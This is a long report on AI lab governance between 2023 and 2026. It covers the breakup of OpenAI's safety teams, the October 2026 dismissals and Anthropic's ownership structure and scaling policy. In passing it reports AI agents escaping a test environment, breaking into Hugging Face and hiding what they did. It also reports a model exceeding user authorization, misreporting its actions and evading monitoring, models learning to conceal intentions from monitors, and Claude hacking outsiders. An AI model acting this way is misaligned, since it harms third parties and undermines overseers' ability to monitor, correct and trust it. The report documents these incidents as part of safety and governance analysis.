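*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* considers tying part of employees' pay to a lab's safety record, as judged by an outside referee. This would give employees, who can threaten to leave, a reason to support a justified delay. But safety is hard to measure, and share awards that pay out after three years do little to discourage work whose dangers may appear much later. The chapter also considers raising money through loans that convert to shares if the company abandons its mission, though few investors may want them. It concludes that the public should not rely on private arrangements if it thinks AI poses serious threats. A legal limit on every lab would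 also address the weakness that defeated OpenAI's board, because employees who moved to Microsoft would face the same limit.

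## OpenAI, 2023 to 2026: safety teams dissolved and safety researchers dismissed

When Altman returned to OpenAI in November 2023, most of its safety staff still worked there. The directors most worried about AI's dangers were leaving the board, so these employees depended on their managers for computing power and a say in releases. Over the next three years, OpenAI closed or broke up several of their teams, lost most of the teams' leaders, and dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026. It also cancelled a major release because of its own safety tests.

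### Superalignment and the 20 percent

In July 2023, OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to look for ways to control AI systems more intelligent than people. The company said it did not yet know how to do this, and it promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years."

For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who all said it never received close to 20 percent. OpenAI's quarterly compute budgets gave the team far less, and the company routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, passed on the refusals. Mira Murati took part in the decisions, although she had complained to Altman in 2022 that the company did everything too fast. Tech Brew reports that The New Yorker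 later put the team's share at about 1 to 2 percent of OpenAI's compute, on the oldest hardware.

The promise was vague enough to make a breach hard to prove. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it would get a fixed amount each year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and most of the rest in the fourth. If OpenAI had secured 1,000 units of computing by July 2023, it owed the team 200 units, or 50 a year if spread evenly over four years. If the company grew until it used 2,000 units a year, those 50 would be only 2.5 percent of the total. On that reading, a team with 1 or 2 percent was still getting less than OpenAI had promised, but the shortfall was much smaller than a comparison with 20 percent suggests.

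It is harder to explain why executives kept refusing the team's requests for more chips when its allocation was far below the target, however the target is interpreted. OpenAI closed the team after ten months, so nobody can know whether the allocation would have reached the target later.

Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after the board crisis. Sutskever never came back to work after it, and they thought he was the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments over compute. Another source said the shortage had started earlier. If so, the team was short of compute even while Sutskever was on the board.

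This counts against the idea that a safety faction can bargain for resources as long as it leaves the schedule alone. That idea assumed capabilities teams could spare compute. Superalignment did not ask OpenAI to delay anything, and OpenAI had publicly promised it compute. But no product depended on the team's research, so executives lost little by turning down its requests when chips were scarce.

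In December 2023, the team published experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising machines smarter than themselves. But according to one of Kahn's sources, the lack of compute held up the team's more ambitious ideas.

Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, and Leike resigned the same week. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) quotes Leike's complaint that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products." OpenAI then told the team's roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them elsewhere in the company. Leike soon joined Anthropic.

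Altman and Brockman thanked Leike and said that safety work had to keep up with each new model. They wanted more testing of models under development and less theory about how to make future ones safe, so the two sides also disagreed about method. Testing current models should catch dangerous behaviour early if it appears gradually. But Superalignment existed because its leaders feared that methods that work on today's models would fail on much more capable ones. Tech Brew reports that Altman later told The New Yorker that his "vibes" were at odds with much of traditional AI safety.

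### Departures and the cost of speaking

Kahn counted at least six other safety researchers who had left OpenAI in the months before the team closed. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, said he had gradually lost trust in the leaders' ability to handle AGI responsibly. In August 2024, he estimated that nearly half of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety were gone.

In Fortune (2024), he said he could not vouch for everyone's reasons but suspected that many of them shared his belief that OpenAI was fairly close to AGI and not ready for it. He also described a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research about AGI's risks, and said communications and lobbying staff had increasing influence over what the company considered appropriate to publish. The loss could also affect ordinary products, since AGI safety research had produced some of the methods that stop current chatbots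 from writing malware or giving instructions for bioweapons.

People who left had a financial reason to keep quiet. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements let it take back vested (already earned) shares from anyone who criticized the company or mentioned the clause. Altman said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. He also said OpenAI had never used it and would change its paperwork. Kahn's sources would speak only anonymously, partly because they feared losing shares. Early accounts of why people left are therefore probably incomplete, and those who did speak openly may have been unusually angry or willing to risk their money.

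OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a Superalignment researcher, in spring 2024. The main official reason was that he had shared a planning document with outside researchers six months earlier, which OpenAI considered a leak. Aschenbrenner had also written a memo to the board about weak security at the company. He said OpenAI told him that the memo was why it had dismissed him instead of giving him a warning. Safety researchers often need to consult people outside the company. The central question in his case was when such consultation becomes a leak, and it came up again in 2026.

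### The teams that followed

Superalignment was the first of four safety teams that OpenAI closed or reorganized in this period.

| Team | When it ended or changed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | May 2024 | Closed after both leaders left; OpenAI reassigned about 25 people |
| AGI Readiness | October 2024 | Closed when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned |
| Mission Alignment | February 2026 | Closed after 16 months; members moved to other teams |
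| Preparedness | July 2026 | Work divided by subject; OpenAI denies that it disbanded the team |

These cases differ a good deal. Brundage left on fairly good terms. He thought he would have more independence and freedom to publish at a nonprofit, and OpenAI offered to support his work. But he named limits on publishing as one reason for leaving, which is consistent with Kokotajlo's complaint.

Çıtak (2026) reports in *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety* that Joshua Achiam, who led the Mission Alignment team, became OpenAI's chief futurist when it closed. Achiam had defended Altman after the 2023 crisis and was a clear example of a safety researcher who chose to stay. Five months later, he announced that he was leaving.

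That February, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed its plan to allow erotica in ChatGPT. According to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*, the company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, and she called the accusation "absolutely false."

In July, OpenAI put all its safety teams under Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, and made her vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left, and Saachi Jain replaced him as interim head, reporting to Glaese. *OpenAI’s Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company* (Zeff, 2026), a WIRED report, quotes a memo from Mark Chen, the chief research officer, who explained that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often. As a result, he wrote, the company had "bigger coordination challenges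 around safety today than ever before." He proposed to solve this problem by reorganizing the safety staff.

The Preparedness team tested models for catastrophic risks, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and designed ways to contain those risks. OpenAI moved the team's first head, Aleksander Mądry, to other work in 2024. A former senior employee said Mądry had once been the only person in a safety role with any real power. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (The Next Web, 2026) repeated a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July.

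OpenAI replied that it had not, and that separate leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The Next Web added this response to the article and acknowledged that it should have asked the company for comment before publishing. Both accounts describe much the same arrangement but differ over whether it is still a team. Dylan Scandinaro, whom OpenAI had hired from Anthropic in February to run Preparedness, stayed to work on AI systems that improve themselves.

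### Embedded or separate

In Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, technology journalist Casey Newton described a cycle he had seen at Meta, Google and Twitter. A company worried about the harm its products may do hires idealistic people to build safeguards. Executives give the work priority for a while, but their enthusiasm fades as commercial pressure grows, and the company cuts the team or absorbs it. Newton was writing about an open letter from eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind, who said confidentiality agreements kept them from warning the public. He also complained that they offered few details.

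OpenAI's treatment of Superalignment fits his description well. But a company might also close a separate safety team because it has found a better way to do the work. Holmes raised that possibility in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, two weeks after Leike's resignation. OpenAI had moved the researchers into its main research organization. Telling the two explanations apart would require knowing whether the researchers continued the same work after the move, and whether they had more or less compute and influence than before.

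In 2026, Chen made the fullest case for embedding safety staff. He wanted them to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. If an embedded tester found that a new model had tried to get around its restrictions, the engineers could change its training that week. A separate team might see the model only when it was nearly finished, when a delay would cost much more. The Next Web adds that warnings can pile up in a central team without anyone acting on them, and that many security organizations have moved their specialists into product teams for this reason.

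Critics reply in The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* that a safety team inside research has less independence and less power to block a launch. A tester embedded in research may report to a manager who is also responsible for releasing the model on time. Dividing the work by subject may also keep specialists from seeing how serious a problem is when it spans two fields. For example, an AI agent that breaks out of a test, steals a password and hides what it did is both a cybersecurity problem and an alignment problem.

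Safety staff get better information when they are embedded, but separation gives them more freedom to object. A lab could have some of both, just as a bank's risk managers can sit beside the traders while someone outside the trading business sets the risk managers' pay and hears their objections. After July, OpenAI's safety staff reported within the same group they were embedded in, so any independent check had to come from above, mainly from the foundation's safety committee.

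Being a separate team did not protect OpenAI's Superalignment group, because a team that doesn't control its own budget has little independence. Superalignment had its own name, leaders and mission, but it depended on the same executives as every other team for chips.

### The dismissals of October 2026

The Wall Street Journal reported on October 1, 2026, that OpenAI had dismissed three safety employees. Two were researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who had worked on the company's investigation of a break-in by its AI agents at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a program manager on the safety team. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) noted early reports that some material might have gone to an outside AI safety organization.

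Fortune (2026) reported that after the break-in, OpenAI had brought in two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI. METR published a detailed report on the incident in late August, about a month before the dismissals.

The three published a four-page letter on October 8. They addressed it to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, its Safety Advisory Group and its Mission Advisory Council (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct*, 2026). In the letter, which Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) describes, they denied leaking concerns to the news site The Information about how hard OpenAI's Astra model was to monitor. The Information had published an article on the subject on September 1. They also denied acting improperly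 in their dealings with METR. They asked OpenAI to keep its most advanced models open to close monitoring and to honour its commitment to have outside safety auditors working inside the company. They feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to end its work with METR or to show auditors much less.

Korbak said OpenAI told him, in conversation and not in writing, that it dismissed him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company accused her of looking at an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and that the IT department never removed it, although she had asked them to when she no longer needed it. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models open to monitoring, and according to the letter, he removed sensitive details from materials before sharing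 them. He believed OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

OpenAI responded on October 9 that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It also told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with multiple violations. It did not connect the dismissals to METR or the break-in.

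By then, OpenAI had not disclosed what the information was, who had received it, which rules the three had broken, or what evidence its investigators had. It also had not explained why the violations called for dismissal rather than a warning. A company may have legal reasons not to discuss former employees, and the employees have an interest in minimizing what they did. Korbak's claim about the reason he was given is especially hard to check because, by his account, OpenAI never put that reason in writing.

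Both accounts could be partly true. An employee can break a real rule while doing useful safety work, and managers can enforce a rule more strictly against someone who has become a nuisance. The alleged offences also seem to differ between the three employees, which makes it harder to explain all three cases by a single leak or a single motive, although one investigation may have turned up several kinds of violation.

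Achiam, who had left by then, took a position between the two sides. 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute, quotes him as saying that safety researchers should not be free to disclose any technical secret. But he thought OpenAI had told the public too little, because whether such damaging action was justified depended on the kind of information involved. His criticism carries some weight because he had publicly defended Altman's honesty, including in court.

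An outside evaluator can examine only what a company shows it, so a contact like Korbak has to decide many times a week whether a detail is something the evaluator needs or a trade secret. If the rules are vague and the penalty for breaking them is dismissal, the safe choice is to share less than they allow, and the evaluator won't know what was left out.

The dismissals could make the remaining staff quieter even if OpenAI was right about all three employees. Wang wrote that the message to those staff was that they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups. The effect depends on why staff believe the three were dismissed, and they have to guess until OpenAI explains. Dismissed employees said in the letter that their former colleagues were already afraid to speak, but they are not the best source for how those colleagues feel.

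### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson published an essay in The Atlantic on October 3 explaining why he had just resigned from OpenAI. He had led transparency work on its safety team and helped lead the writing of the current Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dealing with dangerous capabilities. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) credits him with the safety reports for 12 launches. He had worked at OpenAI for three and a half years, which he said made him one of its longest-serving employees. There is no reported link between his resignation and the three dismissals.

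Robinson said his former colleagues "are smart, work hard, and try to make good choices" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*), but he objected to the way they worked. OpenAI releases a model, looks for problems and improves the safeguards, a method it calls iterative deployment. Robinson argued that this "guarantees periodic failures" (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*) and that the failures grow larger as the models become more capable.

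As an example, he described how OpenAI's safeguards failed again after the company strengthened them following the Hugging Face break-in. A monitoring system raised an alarm about a model in training but did not stop the run, and someone stopped it by hand two and a half hours later. This account comes from 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a long Chinese summary of the essay.

Robinson wanted AI labs to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, where several layers of protection and slow planning keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster. He wrote that he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with practical experience of keeping aircraft safe or reactors from melting down. He also thought that before labs build much stronger models, they should develop ways to make sure models behave safely when nobody is watching. He concluded that pressure for safety had to come from outside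 because everyone at OpenAI was too busy with the next launch to consider large changes.

The comparison with nuclear power has limits. Engineers know fairly well how a reactor can fail, because the physics is settled and they have decades of accidents to study. Nobody knows as much about how AI agents can fail, and releasing models is one way to find out. Achiam had made roughly that argument in defence of the API and ChatGPT, but it is strongest when mistakes are small and reversible. Some of the failures Robinson described happened during training and testing, before any release, so postponing launches would not have prevented them.

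OpenAI responded that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, using more outside testers and improving live monitoring. Some readers online suggested that everyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience should disclose how many shares they own and how many they have sold. Those disclosures would be useful, but they would not show whether the monitoring system had failed.

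Robinson's essay is a different kind of evidence from a dispute over compute. He had a job that a safety faction would want for one of its members. He wrote the rules and oversaw the reports, but still thought he could not get the company to take enough care.

### What the remaining staff achieved

With each major model, OpenAI publishes a system card, a report on the risks its staff tested for and what they found. Outsiders have used such disclosures to criticize the company. OpenAI acknowledged in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 showed worrying kinds of misaligned behaviour compared with earlier models. In September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) released a letter asking why the company had deployed Astra after admitting that it would be harder to monitor and more likely to try to evade monitoring. In both cases, OpenAI's staff had found the problem and the company disclosed it, but still released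 the model.

In 2025, OpenAI researchers also reported that when developers penalize a model for revealing bad intentions in its written reasoning, it can learn to hide those intentions and still misbehave. This gives developers a reason to avoid such penalties, which can weaken the same ability to monitor models that the three dismissed employees were asking OpenAI to preserve.

Whether safety staff can stop a launch is a better test than whether they can publish research, because publishing does not require anyone to give up a launch. In early August, OpenAI slowed work on its next model after finding that the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks had reached what the company calls a critical threshold. The Next Web pointed out that OpenAI did this days after it reportedly broke up its Preparedness team, which would previously have made that judgment, and that the company had not said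 who made it this time.

At the end of September, OpenAI cancelled the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. The company confirmed the decision, according to Geo News' *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns* (2026). Jain's explanation, reported in Kanchwala's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), was that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two tests, which measured whether it stayed within the limits of what users had authorized and whether it reported its actions accurately.

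This cancelled launch is the best evidence for embedding safety teams. Jain reported to Glaese, who was responsible for both research and safety. Critics had warned that a safety team in that position would have less power to delay or block a launch, but OpenAI still cancelled the launch of a model that was due to go into ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent, within weeks.

Several circumstances made it easier for OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra. Its customers already had something new, because it had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two smaller models the week before (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). An agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it has done is also a bad product, so a manager with no interest in catastrophic risk might have held it back. Senators and regulators were also watching the company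 closely after the break-in. The cancellation shows that a test result could still stop a release in September 2026, but not how much of the credit belongs to the safety staff.

### Stability and safety by late 2026

If quarrels between the factions had been the main source of turmoil at OpenAI, the company should have become calmer as the safety faction shrank. It did in one respect, because nobody tried to remove Altman again and OpenAI was able to reorganize repeatedly and release models quickly.

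By August 2026, however, Business Insider had counted twelve executives who had left OpenAI that year. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists the heads of safety and ethics, the chief revenue officer, the former chief operating officer and Altman's deputy among the summer's departures. The deputy had stepped down because of illness. Sources close to the company described the other changes as strategic, or as an overdue removal of weak managers, while Brockman built a new team to compete with Anthropic for business customers. The Financial Times reported that repeated reshuffles had frustrated staff.

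Most of this had little to do with safety. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and rivals were hiring its researchers, at least seven of whom went to Meta in 2025. Murati had left to found Thinking Machines Lab with co-founders including Lilian Weng, the head of safety systems before Heidecke. The loss of much of its safety faction removed one source of conflict but did not make OpenAI stable. It kept losing leaders and producing competitors, and the October dismissals started a new public quarrel.

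It is harder to judge whether OpenAI became safer, because its models were changing faster than its organization. A company that takes the same care each year becomes more dangerous if its models become more capable. In July, Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* that outside experts thought the models behind the break-in might already have reached a level of risk at which OpenAI's own policies called for a temporary halt. The agents' escape from their test environment, which led to the break-in, had gone on for months before anyone caught it. The slowdown in August, the cancelled launch and the decision to let METR investigate are evidence of greater care. OpenAI was probably doing more about risk in 2026 than in 2023, but the risks from its models were probably growing faster than its efforts to reduce them.

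The loss of safety staff cannot explain all of that. A larger safety team might have missed the same break-in, and the people who left might not have persuaded anyone to train models more slowly. But their leaving had no clear benefit to safety. The strongest argument for the reorganizations is that they gave the remaining staff earlier influence, and the main evidence for this so far is the cancelled launch.

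Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who left OpenAI in 2021 to start a nonprofit, joined the OpenAI Foundation's board on September 9, 2026. He also joined its Safety and Security Committee, which has the final say on safety decisions. When he was appointed, he warned of a serious risk that AI could soon escape human control in a catastrophic and irreversible way. Robinson quoted this warning in his essay. Christiano now has a formal power that Leike and Robinson never had, but the committee depends on employees to tell it what they have found. Korbak, Balesni and Wang addressed their letter to the committee, among other bodies.

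## Anthropic since 2021: whether leaving ended the disagreement

Anthropic's founders chose one another after working together at OpenAI. Many of them had come to distrust its chief executive, and the group agreed that AI was dangerous and that careful people should build it. If a breakaway lab can avoid factional conflict by starting with like-minded people, Anthropic had a good chance of avoiding it.

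Anthropic's internal disagreements stayed mostly private for several years. *AI Safety Culture Confronts Capitalism*, a 2024 essay in the newsletter Interconnects, predicted that they would eventually surface as OpenAI's had. It pointed out that Anthropic's founders had repeatedly said they did not want to feed an arms race, yet many people by then thought the company had the strongest public model. The essay also expressed doubt that founding new labs was an effective way to make AI safe, since each one takes longer than the last to catch up, and suggested that worried researchers might do more good at Google.

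### Who controls the company

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, the legal form that OpenAI adopted in 2025. Anthropic's directors may weigh shareholders' profits against the interests of people the company affects and against its mission of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023)).

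In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis uses the sale of Twitter to explain how a benefit corporation differs from an ordinary one. Elon Musk offered so much more than Twitter was worth that its directors' duty to shareholders required them to sell, even if they thought he was the wrong owner. A benefit corporation's directors could have considered more than the price. But the law mostly permits directors to put the mission first rather than requiring them to, and it leaves them to decide how to measure the benefit. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly.

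Anthropic created a Long-Term Benefit Trust to choose some of its directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with no financial interest in the company, who hold a special class of stock that lets them elect and remove directors. The number of directors they elect rose in stages and is now a majority of the board.

In October 2026, Anthropic published its filing to sell shares on the stock market. Under the filing, the founders also get a special share. The table shows the main classes of stock, as described in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

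| Class | Holder | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and others | At most 49.9% of votes, however many shares exist |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of votes on almost everything, including directors the trust does not choose |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it |

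Each of the seven founders owns about 240 million Class A shares. Anthropic has also put 846.8 million shares, about 5 percent of the company, into a fund for public benefit. On those figures, the founders together own roughly a tenth of the company and will control just over half of the shareholder vote.

If most of the founders cannot agree on how to cast their joint share of the votes, it follows the public shareholders' votes. A serious quarrel among the founders would give those investors the decision, so both sides have a good reason to settle it. The founders lose the joint share if their group has fewer than three members for 90 days.

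*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust will run Anthropic only once enough founders have left. Mowshowitz thinks the trustees make a good governance body but not an AI safety body. In October the trustees were the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist, with one seat empty.

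This arrangement avoids the weakness that defeated OpenAI's board in 2023, because the staff chose to work for the people who hold the most authority. It offers much less protection if the founders become more willing to take risks.

### The promise to stop

In September 2023, Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which links a model's capabilities to the safeguards required. The policy set out AI Safety Levels, modelled on the levels laboratories use for handling dangerous germs, with stricter security and safeguards at each higher level. If Anthropic's models became more capable before the matching safeguards were ready, the company would pause training until they were.

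Under a rule like this, a safety researcher who wants to delay a model can argue that it has crossed a threshold or that a safeguard does not work, rather than having to persuade her colleagues that the company should let its rivals get ahead. Her colleagues can investigate whether she is right about the threshold or the safeguard, and dissent seems to help most with questions that can be investigated.

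In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its central promise not to continue training its AI beyond a certain level of capability unless it could guarantee that its safety measures were adequate. *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei says he spends up to 40% of his time* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company blamed competitive pressure and a lack of regulation.

There is a reasonable case for the change. A careful lab that stops alone may lose its influence over customers, governments and other labs while its rivals carry on, and it may be impossible to guarantee that a powerful model is safe. But Anthropic already had rivals when it made the promise. A promise to stop restrains a company only when stopping would hurt it, so Anthropic gave up the promise because of competition just as it was starting to matter.

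Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, included the revision in a list of nine complaints about Anthropic that autumn. He also objected that the company had written a second, weaker compliance framework with no binding rules on how it uses models internally. Internal use matters because a dangerous model could do harm inside a lab before any customer used it, and Calvin noted that Anthropic's model Claude now "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI development tasks.

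*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints the exchange, including Amodei's long reply. Amodei defended both policy changes as necessary for flexibility. He agreed that Anthropic could have handled some other matters better, including a letter to Congress that blamed a misconfiguration for incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders. Anthropic later retreated from the letter.

Amodei also listed choices that had cost Anthropic money, such as delaying its Mythos model, blocking requests that might help someone make a biological weapon, and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz accepts that the costs were substantial, but he thinks other considerations forced several of the choices.

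Since February, Anthropic has also published a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets goals with target dates. One goal, which Anthropic initially had only "moderate confidence" of meeting, was to build an internal system that could find ways around its chemical and biological safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) gives a target date of January 1, 2027, and reports that the company finished on October 6.

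This is useful work, and outsiders can check the dates. Anthropic also keeps the old wording of goals that it completes or substantially changes. But unlike the old promise, a goal of this sort commits the company to do something rather than to stop doing something. Missing a deadline for better testing would be embarrassing but would not by itself delay the next model.

### Keeping staff on one mission

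Amodei said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February that he spends "a third, maybe 40%" of his time on Anthropic's culture. Every two weeks, he speaks to the staff for about an hour from a three- or four-page document, on anything from product strategy to geopolitics, and takes questions. Anthropic had about 2,500 employees at the time, and he said a large fraction of them attended these talks. He also answers employees on the company's internal chat.

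He contrasted this with other, unnamed AI companies where he said people work against one another. At Anthropic, he said, "everyone has faith that everyone else there is working for the right reason." He tries to admit problems and avoid corporate language because he wants employees to believe what he tells them.

This fits the research on trust and conflict, and Amodei had seen the effects of distrust at OpenAI. But he sees the company from the top. Fortnightly talks by a persuasive chief executive also spread his opinions, and Van den Steen's model suggests that people who share beliefs have less reason to test them.

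Anthropic's founders have remained united. All seven still share control through the company that owns their joint vote, whereas xAI had lost half of its founders by February 2026. People who had fallen out would be very unlikely to keep such an arrangement, though it does not prove that all seven still work at Anthropic full time.

It is harder to establish how many ordinary employees stay, and a high figure would not necessarily show that they agree with the company's strategy. Employees who leave before their shares vest lose them, and everyone else has a strong reason to stay when a company is about to go public. These incentives grow with Anthropic's value, which makes retention weaker evidence of what its staff think.

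### Sharma and Coxon

Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher, resigned from Anthropic in February 2026, the same month the company changed its scaling policy. In a two-page letter, he warned of "interconnected crises" beyond AI and described constant "pressures to set aside what matters most", Tech Brew reports. He planned to become "invisible" and study poetry.

Tech Brew does not mention any decision that led him to leave, or any connection with the revised policy. The letter is therefore evidence that a senior member of the safety faction was unhappy at Anthropic, but it gives little indication of what he wanted the company to do differently.

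Jacob Coxon's resignation on September 8 attracted far more attention. Coxon, 27, worked on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge quantity of data. He helped make the models more capable and was not on a safety team, so his case does not fit a division between cautious safety staff and reckless engineers.

Coxon wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was "acting responsibly" and that both were "gambling with our lives" (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He thought their safety work was inadequate under so much competitive pressure, though he did not accuse either company of faking it. He also thought private companies should not decide alone whether to build such systems. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press (*'Gambling with our lives'*, 2026).

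He had been at Anthropic for only four months. Some coverage implied that he had spent three years there, but that period included his time at OpenAI. He told Axios that he left two months before his first Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still owned shares in OpenAI (Mills (2026), in *Scoop*).

He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he worried about what the race would lead it to do later. He described what "sometimes feels like" excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China, which can help people justify pressing on. Four months is too short to learn much about how a company handles dissent, and his complaint was mainly about the industry, so it is better evidence against Anthropic's strategy than against its conduct.

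After Coxon's resignation, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. He believed the company was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks, another current employee, wrote that human extinction could happen in the next few years.

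Those posts support Amodei's claim that people at Anthropic can speak frankly, especially since they appeared less than two months before the company published its share filing. But Hubinger and Coxon agreed about the danger and still reached opposite conclusions about working there, so speaking frankly did not resolve the harder question of whether the company should be in the race.

### What followed the resignation

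Within days, dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) describes a wide range of ideas. Representative Ted Lieu promoted an existing bill to require a human-operated "kill switch" in AI systems. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar said they would introduce legislation to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a special committee on AI.

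Republican leaders, who controlled both chambers, showed little urgency, and the House had only four working days left before the November election. One senior Democrat on a committee said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong", but liked the idea of a special committee because it would save other committees' staff from having to study AI.

The New York City Council invited Coxon to testify on October 5 about a package of AI bills, including one that would give whistleblowers a share of fines. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reports that Anthropic was sending the head of the team that tests its models for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had agreed to attend after the Council's speaker warned that they could face subpoenas.

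Amodei had already published an essay in September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), calling on AI companies to slow down. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. His second was the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which had convinced him that a more capable group of equally misaligned agents could cause catastrophic damage. He noted that similar but less serious incidents had happened at Anthropic.

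Amodei proposed that every frontier lab admit outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's, that democratic governments and companies agree on limits to the rate of progress, and that the United States seek some coordination with authoritarian governments. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for anyone else.

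Coxon's posts may not have prompted Amodei's essay. The essay probably came after the resignation, since early coverage of the resignation does not mention it, but Amodei does not give the resignation as a reason, and much of his thinking was older. He had already complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, online by June, that political institutions move far too slowly for AI. In July, AI company employees had asked for help in slowing development in an open letter. The Associated Press also noted in its report on Coxon that Anthropic had recently promised to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension."

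A plan to let outsiders examine a lab's training methods also probably took more than a few days to develop. Coxon's resignation may have affected when Amodei spoke, or made it easier for him to ask for something so ambitious while the public was paying attention, but the evidence does not show that it changed his mind.

Outside pressure had a clearer effect in October, when someone leaked a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress. Safety advocates complained that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and the company said it would revise it (Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The draft would have overridden much state law. By the end of November, Amodei was arguing that a federal law should mostly set a minimum and leave states free to go further. The link between objection and change is much stronger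 here than in Coxon's case because the company had publicly promised to reconsider.

### The November proposals and the delayed training run

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 30, 2026) outlines a five-part law that would require frontier labs to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also limit how fast labs could use AI systems to build better ones, and regulate the pace of frontier development more generally. Amodei suggests, for example, a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a lab uses a much stronger model to help build the next one.

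He still rejected a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and he believed that companies could build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

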